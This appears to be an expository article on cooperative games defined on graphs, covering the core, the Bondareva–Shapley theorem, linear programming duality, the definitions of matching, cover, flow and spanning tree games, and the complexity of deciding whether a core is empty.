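# Combinatorial optimization games on graphs

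## Background: coalitions, the core and linear programming

A combinatorial optimization game on a graph models cooperation among players who each own part of a network. The amount a group can earn, or must pay, is the optimal value of an optimization problem on the parts its members own. The subject draws on cooperative game theory, which studies how partners who can make binding agreements might divide what they produce together, and on combinatorial optimization, the search for a best choice among finitely many.

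Three players sit at the corners of a triangle, and any two of them can form a team that earns 1. All three together also earn only 1, because each player can be in only one team, which leaves the third without a partner. Vazirani (2021), in *The General Graph Matching Game*, describes such players as members of a tennis club who can enter a tournament as doubles teams. The problem is how the club should divide its winnings.

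Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three shares. No pair gains by leaving the club if

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, since each share appears twice, so the shares must total at least 3/2. The club has only 1 to divide, so some pair would always be better off on its own. If everyone gets 1/3, every pair holds 2/3 but could have 1. If two players take 1/2 each, the third can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both, and then the player now left out can make a similar offer. Vazirani calls the argument folklore.

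### Games, allocations and the core

The triangle is a cooperative game with transferable payoff. Such a game consists of a finite set N of players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of players, called a coalition, with v(∅) = 0. The set N is the grand coalition. "Transferable" means that players can pay one another, so a coalition can split its total in any way. This assumes an ideal money, which Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe as "free from income effects or transfer costs". In the triangle, v is 0 for a single player, 1 for a pair and 1 for all three.

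In a value game, v(S) is the amount that coalition S can earn. In a cost game, c(S) is the amount that S would have to pay to provide for itself.

An allocation divides v(N), or c(N), among the players. Let x(S) be the total share of the players in S. A coalition S blocks an allocation if it would do better alone, meaning that x(S) < v(S) in a value game or x(S) > c(S) in a cost game. The core is the set of allocations that no coalition blocks.

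- Value game: x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.
- Cost game: x(N) = c(N), and x(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S.

The second line is the first with every number multiplied by −1, so results about one kind of game carry over to the other. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) calls the set with the reversed inequalities the anti-core and gives its existence theorem for both sets. Many authors call an allocation an "imputation" and also require either that no share is negative or, as in Shapley and Shubik, that no player gets less than they could earn alone.

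Lloyd Shapley and Donald Gillies introduced the core in the 1950s. It can be empty, as in the triangle, a single point, or a large region. If players 1 and 3 can no longer team up, the triangle becomes a path with player 2 in the middle. Two pair inequalities remain, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. The total is still 1, so the first forces x₃ ≤ 0 and the second forces x₁ ≤ 0. Neither x₁ nor x₃ can be negative, since each player can get 0 alone. The core is therefore the single allocation (0, 1, 0), which gives everything to player 2.

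Vazirani (2023), in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games*, calls the core the "gold standard" for fair profit sharing, but this is a narrow sense of fairness. A core allocation gives every group at least what it could make alone, yet the shares can be very unequal. In the path, players 1 and 3 get nothing because neither has anyone else to leave with.

### Terms from graph theory

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges, each of which joins two vertices. Two vertices joined by an edge are neighbours. For example, five villages numbered 1 to 5 might lie in a ring, with a road from each village to the next and from village 5 back to village 1. The villages are the vertices and the roads are the edges.

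- A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex. Roads 1–2 and 3–4 form one, and village 5 stays unmatched.
- A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. Guards in villages 1, 3 and 4 can watch all five roads; two guards could watch only four.
- An edge cover is a set of edges that touches every vertex. A crew that paves roads 1–2, 3–4 and 4–5 reaches every village.
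- A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex outside it has a neighbour inside it. Clinics in villages 1 and 3 are enough.
- An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Villages 1 and 3 qualify, and no three villages on the ring do.
- A colouring gives each vertex a colour so that neighbours always differ. The ring needs three colours, for instance red, blue, red, blue, green.

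Edges or vertices may also carry weights, and the best matching or cover is then the one with the largest or smallest total weight.

Turning any of these into a game also requires a rule for which part of the graph belongs to a coalition. The usual choice is the induced subgraph. For a set of vertices, this consists of those vertices and all edges between them; for a set of edges, those edges and their endpoints. In the triangle game, each player owns a vertex, and v(S) is the size of the largest matching in the subgraph that S induces.

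*Approximate Core Allocations for Edge Cover Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2023) studies a cost game built in the same way. Each player controls a vertex, and a coalition pays for the cheapest edge cover of its induced subgraph. In the same triangle, with each edge costing 1, a pair needs one edge and pays 1, while all three players need two edges and pay 2. A lone vertex has no edge cover, so single players add no constraint on the shares. In the core each pair would pay at most 1, and adding the three inequalities gives a total of at most 3/2. The three players must pay 2, so this core is also empty.

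### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

In both cases, adding up the pair inequalities was enough to rule out a core allocation. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 independently proved that an argument of this kind exists whenever a core is empty. In the general version, different coalitions' inequalities can have different weights in the sum.

Give every nonempty coalition S a weight λ(S) between 0 and 1, in such a way that for each player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. A value game is balanced if, for every such choice of weights,

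Σ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N),

where the sum runs over all nonempty coalitions. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem is that the core is nonempty if and only if the game is balanced. For a cost game the inequality turns round.

In the triangle, we give each of the three pairs weight 1/2 and every other coalition weight 0. Each player belongs to two pairs, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the weights are admissible. The weighted sum of the coalition values is 3 · 1/2 · 1 = 3/2, which exceeds v(N) = 1, so the game is not balanced and its core is empty.

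Shapley and Shubik interpret the weight λ(S) as the fraction of "himself" that each member of S devotes to the coalition's activity. The activity earns v(S) when all members take part fully, and λ(S)v(S) when they take part at that fraction. A game is balanced if no way of dividing the players' time among coalitions earns more than the grand coalition working full time. In the triangle, each player can spend half the time with each of the other two, and the three half-time pairs together earn 3/2. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the coalitions with weight 1 partition the players, which is why Shapley and Shubik describe balanced sets of coalitions as generalized partitions. The weights need not be equal. With four players, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} at 1/3 each and the triple {2,3,4} at 2/3 use up everyone's time exactly.

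One half of the theorem takes a single line. If x is in the core, then

Σ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S) · x(S) = x(N) = v(N),

where the middle equality holds because each player's share enters with total weight 1. The other half, that a balanced game always has a core allocation, is harder. As *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) recounts, Bondareva derived it from the duality of linear programs and Shapley from convex cones. The two routes are closer than they look, since both rest on the same separating hyperplane theorem, a point that *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022) makes.

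Although there are infinitely many ways to choose the weights, it is enough to check the minimal balanced collections, those that have no suitable weights once any coalition is dropped. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) notes that there are finitely many of these, so the theorem reduces to a finite list of linear inequalities. For three players, there are five such collections besides the grand coalition itself: the three single players together, each of the three splits into a pair and a single player, and the three pairs together. In the triangle, only the collection of three pairs violates the inequality.

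Adding a player to the triangle game can produce a game with a nonempty core. Shapley and Shubik add a player 4 who earns nothing in a pair with anyone, but they let any three players earn 1 and all four earn 2. Giving each player 1/2 is then a core allocation: each pair receives 1, each triple receives 3/2 and the total is 2. Players 1, 2 and 3 by themselves still form the original triangle game, whose core is empty.

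### Linear programs and duality

To solve a linear program is to find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under a list of linear inequalities. The largest matching in the triangle makes a good example. Let z₁₂, z₂₃ and z₁₃ record how far each edge is in use:

maximize z₁₂ + z₂₃ + z₁₃

subject to z₁₂ + z₁₃ ≤ 1, z₁₂ + z₂₃ ≤ 1, z₁₃ + z₂₃ ≤ 1, and no z negative.

Each vertex has one inequality, which keeps that vertex from being in more than one team. If every z must be 0 or 1, the solutions are the matchings and the maximum is 1. The linear relaxation also allows fractional values, so setting z to 1/2 on every edge satisfies all the inequalities and gives 3/2.

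Could some other fractional solution do better? Multiply each vertex inequality by 1/2 and add them up: the left side is z₁₂ + z₂₃ + z₁₃ and the right side is 3/2, so the answer is no. Other multipliers give other bounds. Take any y₁, y₂, y₃ ≥ 0 with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, y₂ + y₃ ≥ 1 and y₁ + y₃ ≥ 1. The same addition proves that no fractional matching exceeds y₁ + y₂ + y₃. This is weak duality: each admissible choice of multipliers puts a ceiling on every solution of the original program. Finding the lowest such ceiling is again a linear program, the dual:

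minimize y₁ + y₂ + y₃

subject to y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, y₂ + y₃ ≥ 1, y₁ + y₃ ≥ 1, and no y negative.

Strong duality is the deeper fact that the two optima are equal whenever both programs have admissible solutions. For the triangle, both equal 3/2. If the multipliers must also be 0 or 1, the dual becomes the problem of finding a smallest vertex cover, which has size 2 in the triangle. The largest matching has size 1, so the common fractional optimum lies between the two integer optima.

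The constraints of the dual are the pair inequalities of the tennis club, with y in place of x, so its optimum is the smallest total payment that would satisfy every pair. The club's earnings fall short of this by 1/2. On the path, where players 1 and 3 cannot team up, the relaxation gives 1, exactly what the players can earn, and the dual solution (0, 1, 0) is the core allocation found earlier. The path illustrates a general result that Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi proved in *Optimization Games on Graphs* (1997): for a broad class of graph games, the core is nonempty exactly when the relaxation has a whole-number optimum.

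Duality also proves the remaining direction of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Consider the linear program that minimizes x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for all coalitions S, including N itself. The core is nonempty exactly when the minimum is v(N). The dual maximizes Σ λ(S) · v(S) over the admissible weights, and the game is balanced exactly when that maximum is at most v(N). The minimum equals the maximum by strong duality, so the core is nonempty exactly when the game is balanced. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) presents the theorem this way.

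The theorem is disappointing as a practical test, though. Vazirani judged that it had "no useful algorithmic consequences", because its linear program has a variable for every coalition and is not built around any combinatorial structure. Thirty players can form more than a billion coalitions, whereas the matching program for them needs at most 435 variables, one for each possible pair, and thirty vertex inequalities.

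### P, NP and coNP

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. It includes the question of whether a given linear program can reach a given value.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. "Can this graph be coloured with three colours?" is in NP because such a colouring proves that the answer is "yes". coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has a short proof of this kind. "Does this graph need more than three colours?" is in coNP because a colouring with three colours proves that the answer is "no". Linear programs have short proofs for both answers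 because of duality. A solution of the program proves that it can reach a given value, and a solution of the dual proves that it cannot.

Every decision problem in P is also in both NP and coNP. Most researchers expect NP to contain problems outside P, but nobody has published a proof, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved at the end of November 2026.

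## How a graph problem becomes a cooperative game

Turning an optimization problem on a graph into a cooperative game requires specifying what each player owns, which part of the graph a coalition may use, what the coalition optimizes there, and whether the optimal value is a profit or a cost. Different choices can turn the same graph into games that have the same total value for the grand coalition but differ in most other ways.

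In the path a–b–c–d, with edges ab, bc and cd, the largest matching is {ab, cd}, of size 2. The smallest vertex cover also has size 2, for instance {b, c}, because ab and cd share no vertex and each needs one. A single vertex dominates at most itself and two neighbours, so a dominating set needs two vertices as well, such as a and d. The smallest edge cover and the largest independent set also have size 2, and the graph needs two colours. In all six problems the grand coalition therefore has a value of 2 to share or a cost of 2 to pay, and any difference between the games must come from the smaller coalitions.

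### What players own and what coalitions may use

In the standard games, each player owns one vertex or one edge. The choice originally depended on the application. Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi trace the early models in *Some Duality Properties of Combinatorial Optimization Games*. In 1973, Claus and Kleitman asked how the many users of a communication network should share its cost, and vertices naturally represent those users. In 1982, Kalai and Zemel gave each player one arc (a directed edge) of a network that carries a flow. In Owen's linear production games of 1975, each player instead brings a stock of resources, and a coalition pools its members' stocks.

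A coalition can usually use the subgraph induced by the vertices or edges its members own. In *Partitioned Combinatorial Optimization Games* (Chen, Hatschka and Simola, 2025), a set of vertices induces a subgraph with every edge between them, and a set of edges induces a subgraph with only those edges and their endpoints. On the path abcd, the vertices a, b and d induce the edge ab and leave d isolated. The edges ab and cd induce a subgraph that contains all four vertices but not the edge bc, which the four vertices themselves would induce.

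When the players are edges, some papers, such as *Core Stability of Vertex Cover Games* (Fang, Kong and Zhao, 2008), keep all the vertices of the graph in each coalition's subgraph. This doesn't affect the minimum vertex cover, because a vertex without edges has nothing to cover. It would matter for a spanning tree, which is a set of edges that links all vertices without forming a cycle. The edge ab is a spanning tree of its two endpoints, but not of the whole path.

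The table gives the usual definitions for unweighted graphs, except that the edges in the spanning tree game have costs. The definitions of the first five games and the flow game follow Deng and colleagues, and those of the other two follow Chen and colleagues.

| Game | A player owns | A coalition may use | Its value or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | a vertex | the subgraph its vertices induce | value: size of a largest matching |
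| Vertex cover | an edge | the subgraph its edges induce | cost: size of a smallest vertex cover |
| Edge cover | a vertex | every edge that touches one of its vertices | cost: fewest edges that together touch all its vertices |
| Independent set | an edge | the vertices all of whose edges it owns | value: size of a largest independent set among them |
| Colouring | a vertex | the subgraph its vertices induce | cost: fewest colours |
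| Dominating set | a vertex | the subgraph its vertices induce | cost: size of a smallest dominating set |
| Flow | an edge | its own edges, between a fixed source and sink | value: largest flow from source to sink |
| Spanning tree | a vertex other than the supply vertex | the subgraph induced by its vertices and the supply vertex | cost: total cost of a cheapest spanning tree |

A flow sends material from the source to the sink without exceeding any edge's capacity, and the amount entering every other vertex equals the amount leaving it. If each edge has capacity 1, the largest flow equals the largest number of source-to-sink paths no two of which share an edge. In the spanning tree game, nobody owns the supply vertex, which might be a power plant that every customer needs to reach.

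### The path with vertices as players

The next table gives the values on the path when each vertex is a player. It includes vertex cover and independent set, whose players are edges in the first table. Both columns use the plain induced-subgraph rule. The edge cover column uses the wider rule from the first table.

| Coalition | Matching | Vertex cover | Edge cover | Independent set | Colouring | Dominating set |
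|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any single vertex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {a,b}, {b,c} or {c,d} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {a,c}, {b,d} or {a,d} | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {a,b,c} or {b,c,d} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {a,b,d} or {a,c,d} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the matching game, neighbours a and b earn a match by forming a coalition. In the colouring game, the same coalition needs two colours because neighbours cannot share one. In the dominating set game, a coalition of a, b and c needs only one facility, at b, because b is adjacent to both a and c. Without b, a and c need two facilities.

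The matching and vertex cover columns are identical because the path is bipartite, which means that its vertices split into two groups, here {a, c} and {b, d}, with edges only between the groups. König's theorem, which Fang and colleagues quote, is that the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover of a bipartite graph have the same size. The theorem also applies to every induced subgraph of the path. The edge cover and independent set columns are identical too.

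Yet the games behind identical columns are very different, because one column of each pair lists gains and the other lists costs. In the first pair, matching is a value game with many core allocations on the path. One of them gives each player 1/2, so neighbouring pairs receive exactly the 1 they could earn. When the same numbers are costs, there are no core allocations. A lone vertex has no edge to cover and would pay 0 by itself, so it leaves if charged any positive amount, but the four players together must pay 2.

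The second pair gives the opposite result. If the numbers are costs, charging each vertex 1/2 is in the core. The core is empty if they are values, because each of the four vertices can earn 1 alone but the grand coalition earns only 2 in total.

### The path with edges as players

The difficulty in the vertex cover game disappears on the path when the edges are the players. Each edge alone needs one vertex to cover it. Two edges that share a vertex also need only one, since that vertex covers both, but ab and cd together need two. In the table, the flow runs from a to d.

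| Coalition | Vertex cover | Matching | Independent set | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {ab} or {cd} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {bc} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {ab,bc} or {bc,cd} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {ab,cd} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| all three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The vertex cover game on this path has exactly one core allocation. Since ab and bc together pay at most 1 of the total of 2, cd must pay at least 1. It also pays at most 1, its cost alone, so its share is exactly 1. The same argument applied to bc and cd fixes the share of ab at 1, which leaves 0 for bc. Chen and colleagues use this path as their first example and find the same allocation. Their second example is a triangle, where the core is empty even with edges as the players. Any two edges share a vertex, so a pair costs 1 and all three cost 2, as in the edge cover game on the triangle, whose core is also empty.

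The matching game, by contrast, can have an empty core when edges are the players. A single edge is a matching of size 1, so ab and bc can each claim 1, but together they earn only 1 because they share the vertex b. On the whole path, the three edges claim 3 in total and the grand coalition earns 2. In any graph, the total claimed by single edges equals the number of edges, so a core allocation exists only if no two edges share a vertex. Deng and colleagues nevertheless include a bipartite matching game "with edge players" in a list of games whose core is never empty. This must be a slip, since the core allocations they then describe are combinations of vertex covers and so assign shares to vertices. In their main treatment of matching, the players are vertices.

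In the choices of players that work, each player corresponds to a constraint of the optimization problem. In a matching game, the players are the vertices, each of which can be matched only once. In a vertex cover game, the players are the edges, each of which must be covered. Deng and colleagues build this rule into the matrix form of their games. A coalition that leaves takes its constraints with it, along with the capacity or need they represent.

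### Where the plain induced-subgraph rule does not apply

For edge cover, the plain rule defines no cost for a single vertex in either the triangle or the path, nor for a and c together on the path. Deng and colleagues therefore let a coalition S use any edge of the graph. Its cost is the smallest number of edges that together touch every vertex of S, even if some of those edges have an end outside S. They require only that the graph has no isolated vertex, since otherwise no edge cover exists.

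This fits the setting in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (2010), where the edges are resources for sale and each vertex is a player who needs at least one of its edges bought. For example, a village that wants a paved road can pay for one even if the village at the other end pays nothing. On the path, vertex a acting alone buys edge ab and pays 1. Vertices a and c together need two edges and pay 2.

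With equal edge costs, the wider rule matters only for coalitions in which some member has no neighbour in the coalition. In any other coalition, each member covered by an outgoing edge could be covered by an inside edge at the same cost. With unequal costs, the wider rule can also lower the cost for these other coalitions. Suppose that ab and cd cost 1 each and bc costs 5. Under the plain rule, the coalition of b and c must use bc, at a cost of 5. Under the wider rule, it can use ab and cd instead, at a total cost of 2.

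Lu and colleagues refer to the induced subgraph in their summary, but their formal definition also lets a coalition use edges that leave it. In the triangle with unit costs, this gives each lone vertex a cost of 1 where it had none before. Each pair still pays at most 1 in total, so the core stays empty. If no share may be negative, the two rules always give the same core, because under either rule an allocation of the full cost is in the core exactly when the two ends of every edge together pay no more than that edge costs. Lu and colleagues prove this condition for the wider rule, and the same argument works for the induced subgraph. If the condition holds for every edge, adding it up over the edges a coalition buys shows that its members pay no more than those edges cost.

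The independent set game departs from the plain rule in the opposite direction, by restricting which vertices a coalition may count. The players are edges, and a coalition may count a vertex only if it contains every edge at that vertex. On the path with edges ab, bc and cd, the edge bc alone earns 0, because b also touches ab and c also touches cd. The edges ab and cd earn 1 each, from a and d. If each edge could count its endpoints freely, bc would also earn 1 alone, and the total of 2 would be too small to give all three edges 1 each. Under the stricter rule, giving 1 to ab, 0 to bc and 1 to cd is a core allocation.

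Readers need to check which of these games an author means. Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, also study an "independent set game", but with vertices as players and the plain rule, as in the vertex table above, where each player can earn 1 alone. *Dominating set games* (2004) defines three versions of the domination game, which differ in the vertices and edges that a coalition may use.

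The spanning tree game adds the supply vertex to every coalition, but some coalitions may still be unable to connect to it. On the path abcd with supply vertex a, for example, c cannot connect without b. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a complete graph, with a priced edge between every pair of vertices. Suppose the three edges of the path cost 1 each and the missing edges ac, ad and bd cost 3 each. Then b alone pays 1, while c and d would each pay 3 alone. Together, b and c pay 2, b and d pay 4, c and d also pay 4, and all three pay 3.

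Researchers still create new games by changing what a coalition optimizes. In *The Core and the Nucleolus of $S$-$T$ Transversal Games* (2026), the vertices fall into two classes, S and T, and the players are edges. A connector is a set of edges that links every vertex by a path to some vertex in the other class. A coalition earns the largest number of connectors it can form without using an edge twice. For example, the path with edges ab, bc and cd could have a and c in S and b and d in T. A coalition then earns 1 if it contains both ab and cd, and 0 otherwise, so bc contributes nothing. In the flow game from a to d on the same path, the players are also the edges, but a coalition needs all three to earn anything.

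### Superadditivity and monotonicity

A value game is superadditive if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint coalitions S and T, meaning that they never lose by joining. A cost game is subadditive if c(S ∪ T) ≤ c(S) + c(T) for all such S and T. Either kind of game is monotone if adding players to a coalition never lowers its value or cost.

| Game | Superadditive or subadditive, as required | Monotone |
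|---|---|---|
| Matching, vertex players | yes | yes |
| Vertex cover, edge players | yes | yes |
| Edge cover, wider rule | yes | yes |
| Independent set, edge players | yes | yes |
| Colouring | yes | yes |
| Flow | yes | yes |
| Dominating set, induced subgraph | yes | no |
| Spanning tree | yes | no |
| Matching, edge players | no | yes |
| Vertex cover, vertex players | no | yes |
| Independent set, vertex players | no | yes |

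Most of the "yes" entries in the middle column can be proved by combining the two coalitions' solutions. The union of two matchings on separate sets of vertices is a matching. Two covers or two dominating sets combine into one for the merged coalition, as do two colourings if they use different colours. Two spanning trees meet at the supply vertex, so together they connect everyone. The independent set game with edge players needs one more step. A coalition must own every edge at a vertex to count it, so an edge between a vertex counted by S and a vertex counted by T would have to belong to both coalitions. This is impossible, so the union of the two independent sets is also independent.

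The three games that fail in the middle column are the same three that caused problems on the path. When the players are vertices, a and b each earn 1 alone in the independent set game but only 1 in total together. In the vertex cover game, each pays 0 alone, but together they pay 1. Such failures leave the core empty whenever the players could split into groups that do better in total than the grand coalition.

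Aziz and de Keijzer study which split of the players into coalitions maximizes the total value. For matching with vertex players and for flow, they prove that the grand coalition is always a best choice, by the argument just given. For independent sets with vertex players, the best split puts each player alone, which gives a total of 4 on the path instead of 2. This split is simple even though the value of the grand coalition is NP-hard to compute, meaning that a polynomial-time method for computing it would yield one for every problem in NP.

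Changing the objective can destroy superadditivity even when the owners and permitted edges stay the same. In a ring of four vertices, with the source and sink at opposite corners and a different player owning each edge, two separate two-edge routes connect the source to the sink. In the flow game with unit capacities, the owners of either route earn 1 and all four players together earn 2, so giving each player 1/2 is a core allocation. Aziz and de Keijzer also define a path game, in which a coalition earns 1 if it can connect the source to the sink and 0 if it cannot. The owners of each route still earn 1 on their own, but the grand coalition also earns only 1, so the game is not superadditive and its core is empty.

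A superadditive game can still have an empty core. In the tennis club's triangle, any pair earns 1 and a third player adds 0, so the game is superadditive, but its core is empty.

Monotonicity fails for a different reason. A new member needs to be served, but its vertex may also be a useful place for a facility. In the dominating set game on the path, a and c pay 2, but if b joins them, they can put one facility at b and pay 1. If a coalition could place facilities on vertices it does not own, a and c would pay 1 from the start, and the cost could never fall as members joined. The wider rule in the edge cover game makes it monotone in the same way. With the unequal prices used earlier, b and c would pay 5 under the plain rule, while the full path pays only 2.

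In a monotone cost game, no player's share in a core allocation can be negative. The other players pay at most c(N∖{i}), their cost without player i, so i must pay at least c(N) − c(N∖{i}), which is 0 or more. The spanning tree game is not always monotone, so a share can be negative. In the example with supply vertex a, players c and d would pay 4 without b, while all three together pay 3. The division that charges c and d 2 each and pays b 1 therefore meets every core condition. Vertex b is paid because it provides a cheap route to the supply. Chen and colleagues restrict allocations to nonnegative numbers, which excludes this division but allows others, such as charging each player 1.

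## Describing the game by a graph instead of a table of values

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty coalitions. For thirty players, a table with one value per coalition has 1,073,741,823 entries. A graph on thirty vertices has at most 30 · 29/2 = 435 edges, so 435 yes-or-no answers describe it. The graph and a rule such as "the size of a largest matching in the induced subgraph" together determine every entry in the table. If each of the thirty players owns one edge instead, a list of thirty pairs of endpoints is enough.

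In *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming*, Könemann and Toth (2020) use the term "compact representation" for information that determines the value function in this way. Its length should be at most polynomial in the number of players. Edge weights add only one number per edge, so a weighted graph is still compact unless the numbers are extremely long.

### How few games a graph can describe

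A graph on thirty labelled vertices has 435 possible edges, each either present or absent, so there are 2⁴³⁵ such graphs. A fixed rule produces one game from each graph, so it produces at most that many games. There are far more possible tables of values, 2 to the power 1,073,741,823, even if every entry must be 0 or 1. With five players, there are 1,024 graphs and 2,147,483,648 such tables. Coalitions in five-player matching games can also have the value 2. Allowing that value makes more tables possible, so matching games make up an even smaller share of them. This share shrinks towards zero as players are added.

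Even with weighted edges, a graph cannot describe every game. *On the Set of Balanced Games* notes that the games on n players form a space of dimension 2ⁿ − 1. A weighted graph has at most n(n − 1)/2 edge weights. With three players, the graph has three weights, while the table has seven entries. Ieong and Shoham conclude in *Marginal Contribution Nets* that no single scheme can describe all games concisely.

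Even quite simple games can fall outside a family. In a matching game, a lone player is always worth 0, no coalition earns more than half its number of members, and a newcomer adds at most 1. A pair earns 1 exactly when an edge joins its members, so the values of the pairs determine the graph and therefore all the other values. If three players can earn 1 together but no two of them can earn anything, their game is not a matching game. The pair values would require a graph without edges, and in that graph the three players would earn 0 together.

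In the majority game, a coalition earns 1 if it contains more than half the players and 0 otherwise. With three players, this is the matching game on the tennis club's triangle. With five players, it is not a matching game, because trios earn 1 while pairs earn 0, and a trio in a matching game can earn only as much as its best pair. Flow games cover a much wider range of games if a player may own several edges. They can then describe every nonnegative game whose restriction to any coalition has a nonempty core, though some of these games need enormous networks.

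### The cost of evaluating a coalition

When a graph describes the game, finding a coalition's value requires solving an optimization problem instead of looking the value up in a table.

For some families this is quick. To find a minimum-cost spanning tree, one can go through the edges in order of increasing cost and keep each edge that does not close a cycle. To find a largest matching, one can start with any matching and look for a path between two unmatched vertices whose edges alternate between outside and inside the matching. Swapping the two kinds of edge along this path adds one edge to the matching. On the path abcd, the matching {bc} leaves a and d unmatched, and the swap produces {ab, cd}. Finding such paths in a general graph takes some care, but polynomial-time algorithms exist.

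Chen and colleagues chose two easy and two hard problems for their comparison, noting that vertex cover and dominating set are NP-hard. Such problems can be easier on special graphs, such as bipartite graphs, where König's theorem lets one compute a largest matching instead of a smallest vertex cover.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Complexity of constructing solutions in the core based on synergies among coalitions*, treat the difficulty of computing a coalition's value as a separate obstacle from the number of coalitions. In their example, haulage companies pool their trucks and deliveries, and each possible coalition has its own vehicle routing problem. Taking a full table of values as given ignores this work, because all of those problems must be solved to fill it in.

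They also propose a compact form that separates the two obstacles. It lists values only for coalitions whose members gain something new by working together. Any other coalition earns the best total it can reach by splitting into listed ones. Matching games fit this form, with each single player listed at 0 and each edge at 1. To test an allocation, it is enough to check the listed coalitions, because if a coalition that splits into several parts earns more than its members' shares, at least one part does too. However, finding the best split is NP-hard in general, and so is deciding whether a core allocation exists. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the second problem is hard only because of the first, since it can be solved in polynomial time when the input includes the value of the grand coalition.

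### What "efficient" means for each description

With the full table as input, core membership is easy to check by adding up the members' shares for each coalition and comparing the sum with the table entry. Core existence takes one linear program, the one that minimizes x(N) in the duality proof of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. It has n variables and 2ⁿ − 1 constraints, one for each table entry. Since linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, both questions are in P when input size is measured by the table's length. For core existence, this is stronger than the remark by Chen and colleagues, which says only that the problem is in NP for a full table.

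When the input is a graph, the two procedures still go through every coalition, so their running time is now exponential in the length of the input. For thirty players this may not matter, because a computer that checks a billion coalitions per second would finish in about a second. For sixty players, the graph has at most 1,770 edges, but the same computer would need more than 36 years.

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, put "efficiently" in quotation marks when they discuss games given as tables. They propose judging notions of fairness by how much computation they require, because real decision makers have limited resources for reasoning. This test is informative only when the game is described compactly, since a table already lists every coalition. For a game described by a graph, an efficient algorithm must use the graph's structure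 to avoid listing the coalitions, and whether it can depends on the family of games.

### A short proof that a core is empty

If the value of any given coalition can be computed in polynomial time, then testing whether an allocation is in the core is in coNP. When an allocation is not in the core, a single blocking coalition proves it, because anyone can compute that coalition's value and compare it with the total of its members' shares.

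It is harder to prove that the core is empty, because different allocations may have different blocking coalitions. The weights in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem rule out all allocations at once, but there could be a weight for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. For this reason, Ieong and Shoham left open whether core existence is in coNP for their games.

In fact, n coalitions are always enough. If the core is empty, then by the theorem there are admissible weights with Σ λ(S) · v(S) > v(N). Each player's weights must add up to 1, which gives n equations. If more than n coalitions have positive weight, there are more unknowns than equations, so these weights can move in some direction or its opposite without violating any equation. In at least one of the two directions, the weighted sum of values does not fall. Since every player's total stays at 1, some weights must decrease, and eventually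 one of them reaches 0 and its coalition drops out. Repeating this step leaves at most n coalitions, whose weighted sum is still greater than v(N).

In the tennis club's triangle, suppose each pair has weight 0.4 and each single player has weight 0.2. The weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1, and the weighted sum of all the coalitions' values is 1.2. Since the club earns only 1, the core is empty.

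1. Lower the weights of {1} and {2} to 0 and raise that of {1,2} to 0.6. Four coalitions remain, and the sum rises to 1.4.
2. Lower {1,2} by 0.1 and {3} by 0.2, and raise {1,3} and {2,3} by 0.1 each. Now {3} drops out too, which leaves the three pairs at 1/2 each and a sum of 1.5.

The weights are also short to write down. Bludov and Zuev (2025) prove in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* that a minimal balanced collection has at most n members and only one possible set of weights, all of them rational. The weights solve a system of equations whose coefficients are 0 or 1, so by Cramer's rule each weight is a ratio of two determinants. Each determinant is at most n! in absolute value, so it takes at most roughly n log n binary digits to write. Verifying the proof requires computing the values of the listed coalitions and the grand coalition, at most n + 1 in all. For a matching game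 with thirty players, that is at most 31 matching problems.

Core existence is therefore in coNP for every compact representation whose values are quick to compute. *Infeasibility Certificates and the Complexity of the Core in Coalitional Games* (Scarcello, Malizia and Palopoli) settled the open question for all such representations. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) gives a geometric proof related to Helly's theorem. By that theorem, if a finite family of more than n convex sets in n-dimensional space has no common point, then some n + 1 of those sets have no common point. In the proof, one of these n + 1 sets comes from the limit on what the grand coalition can distribute, and the others come from at most n coalitions.

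A short proof may still be hard to find. Bludov and Zuev show that the number of minimal balanced collections grows like 2^(n² − n + 1)/n!. For thirty players the formula gives about 2⁷⁶³, far more than the number of coalitions. Complete lists exist only for up to seven players. Membership in coNP is only an upper bound on the difficulty, and some families of graph games are much easier.

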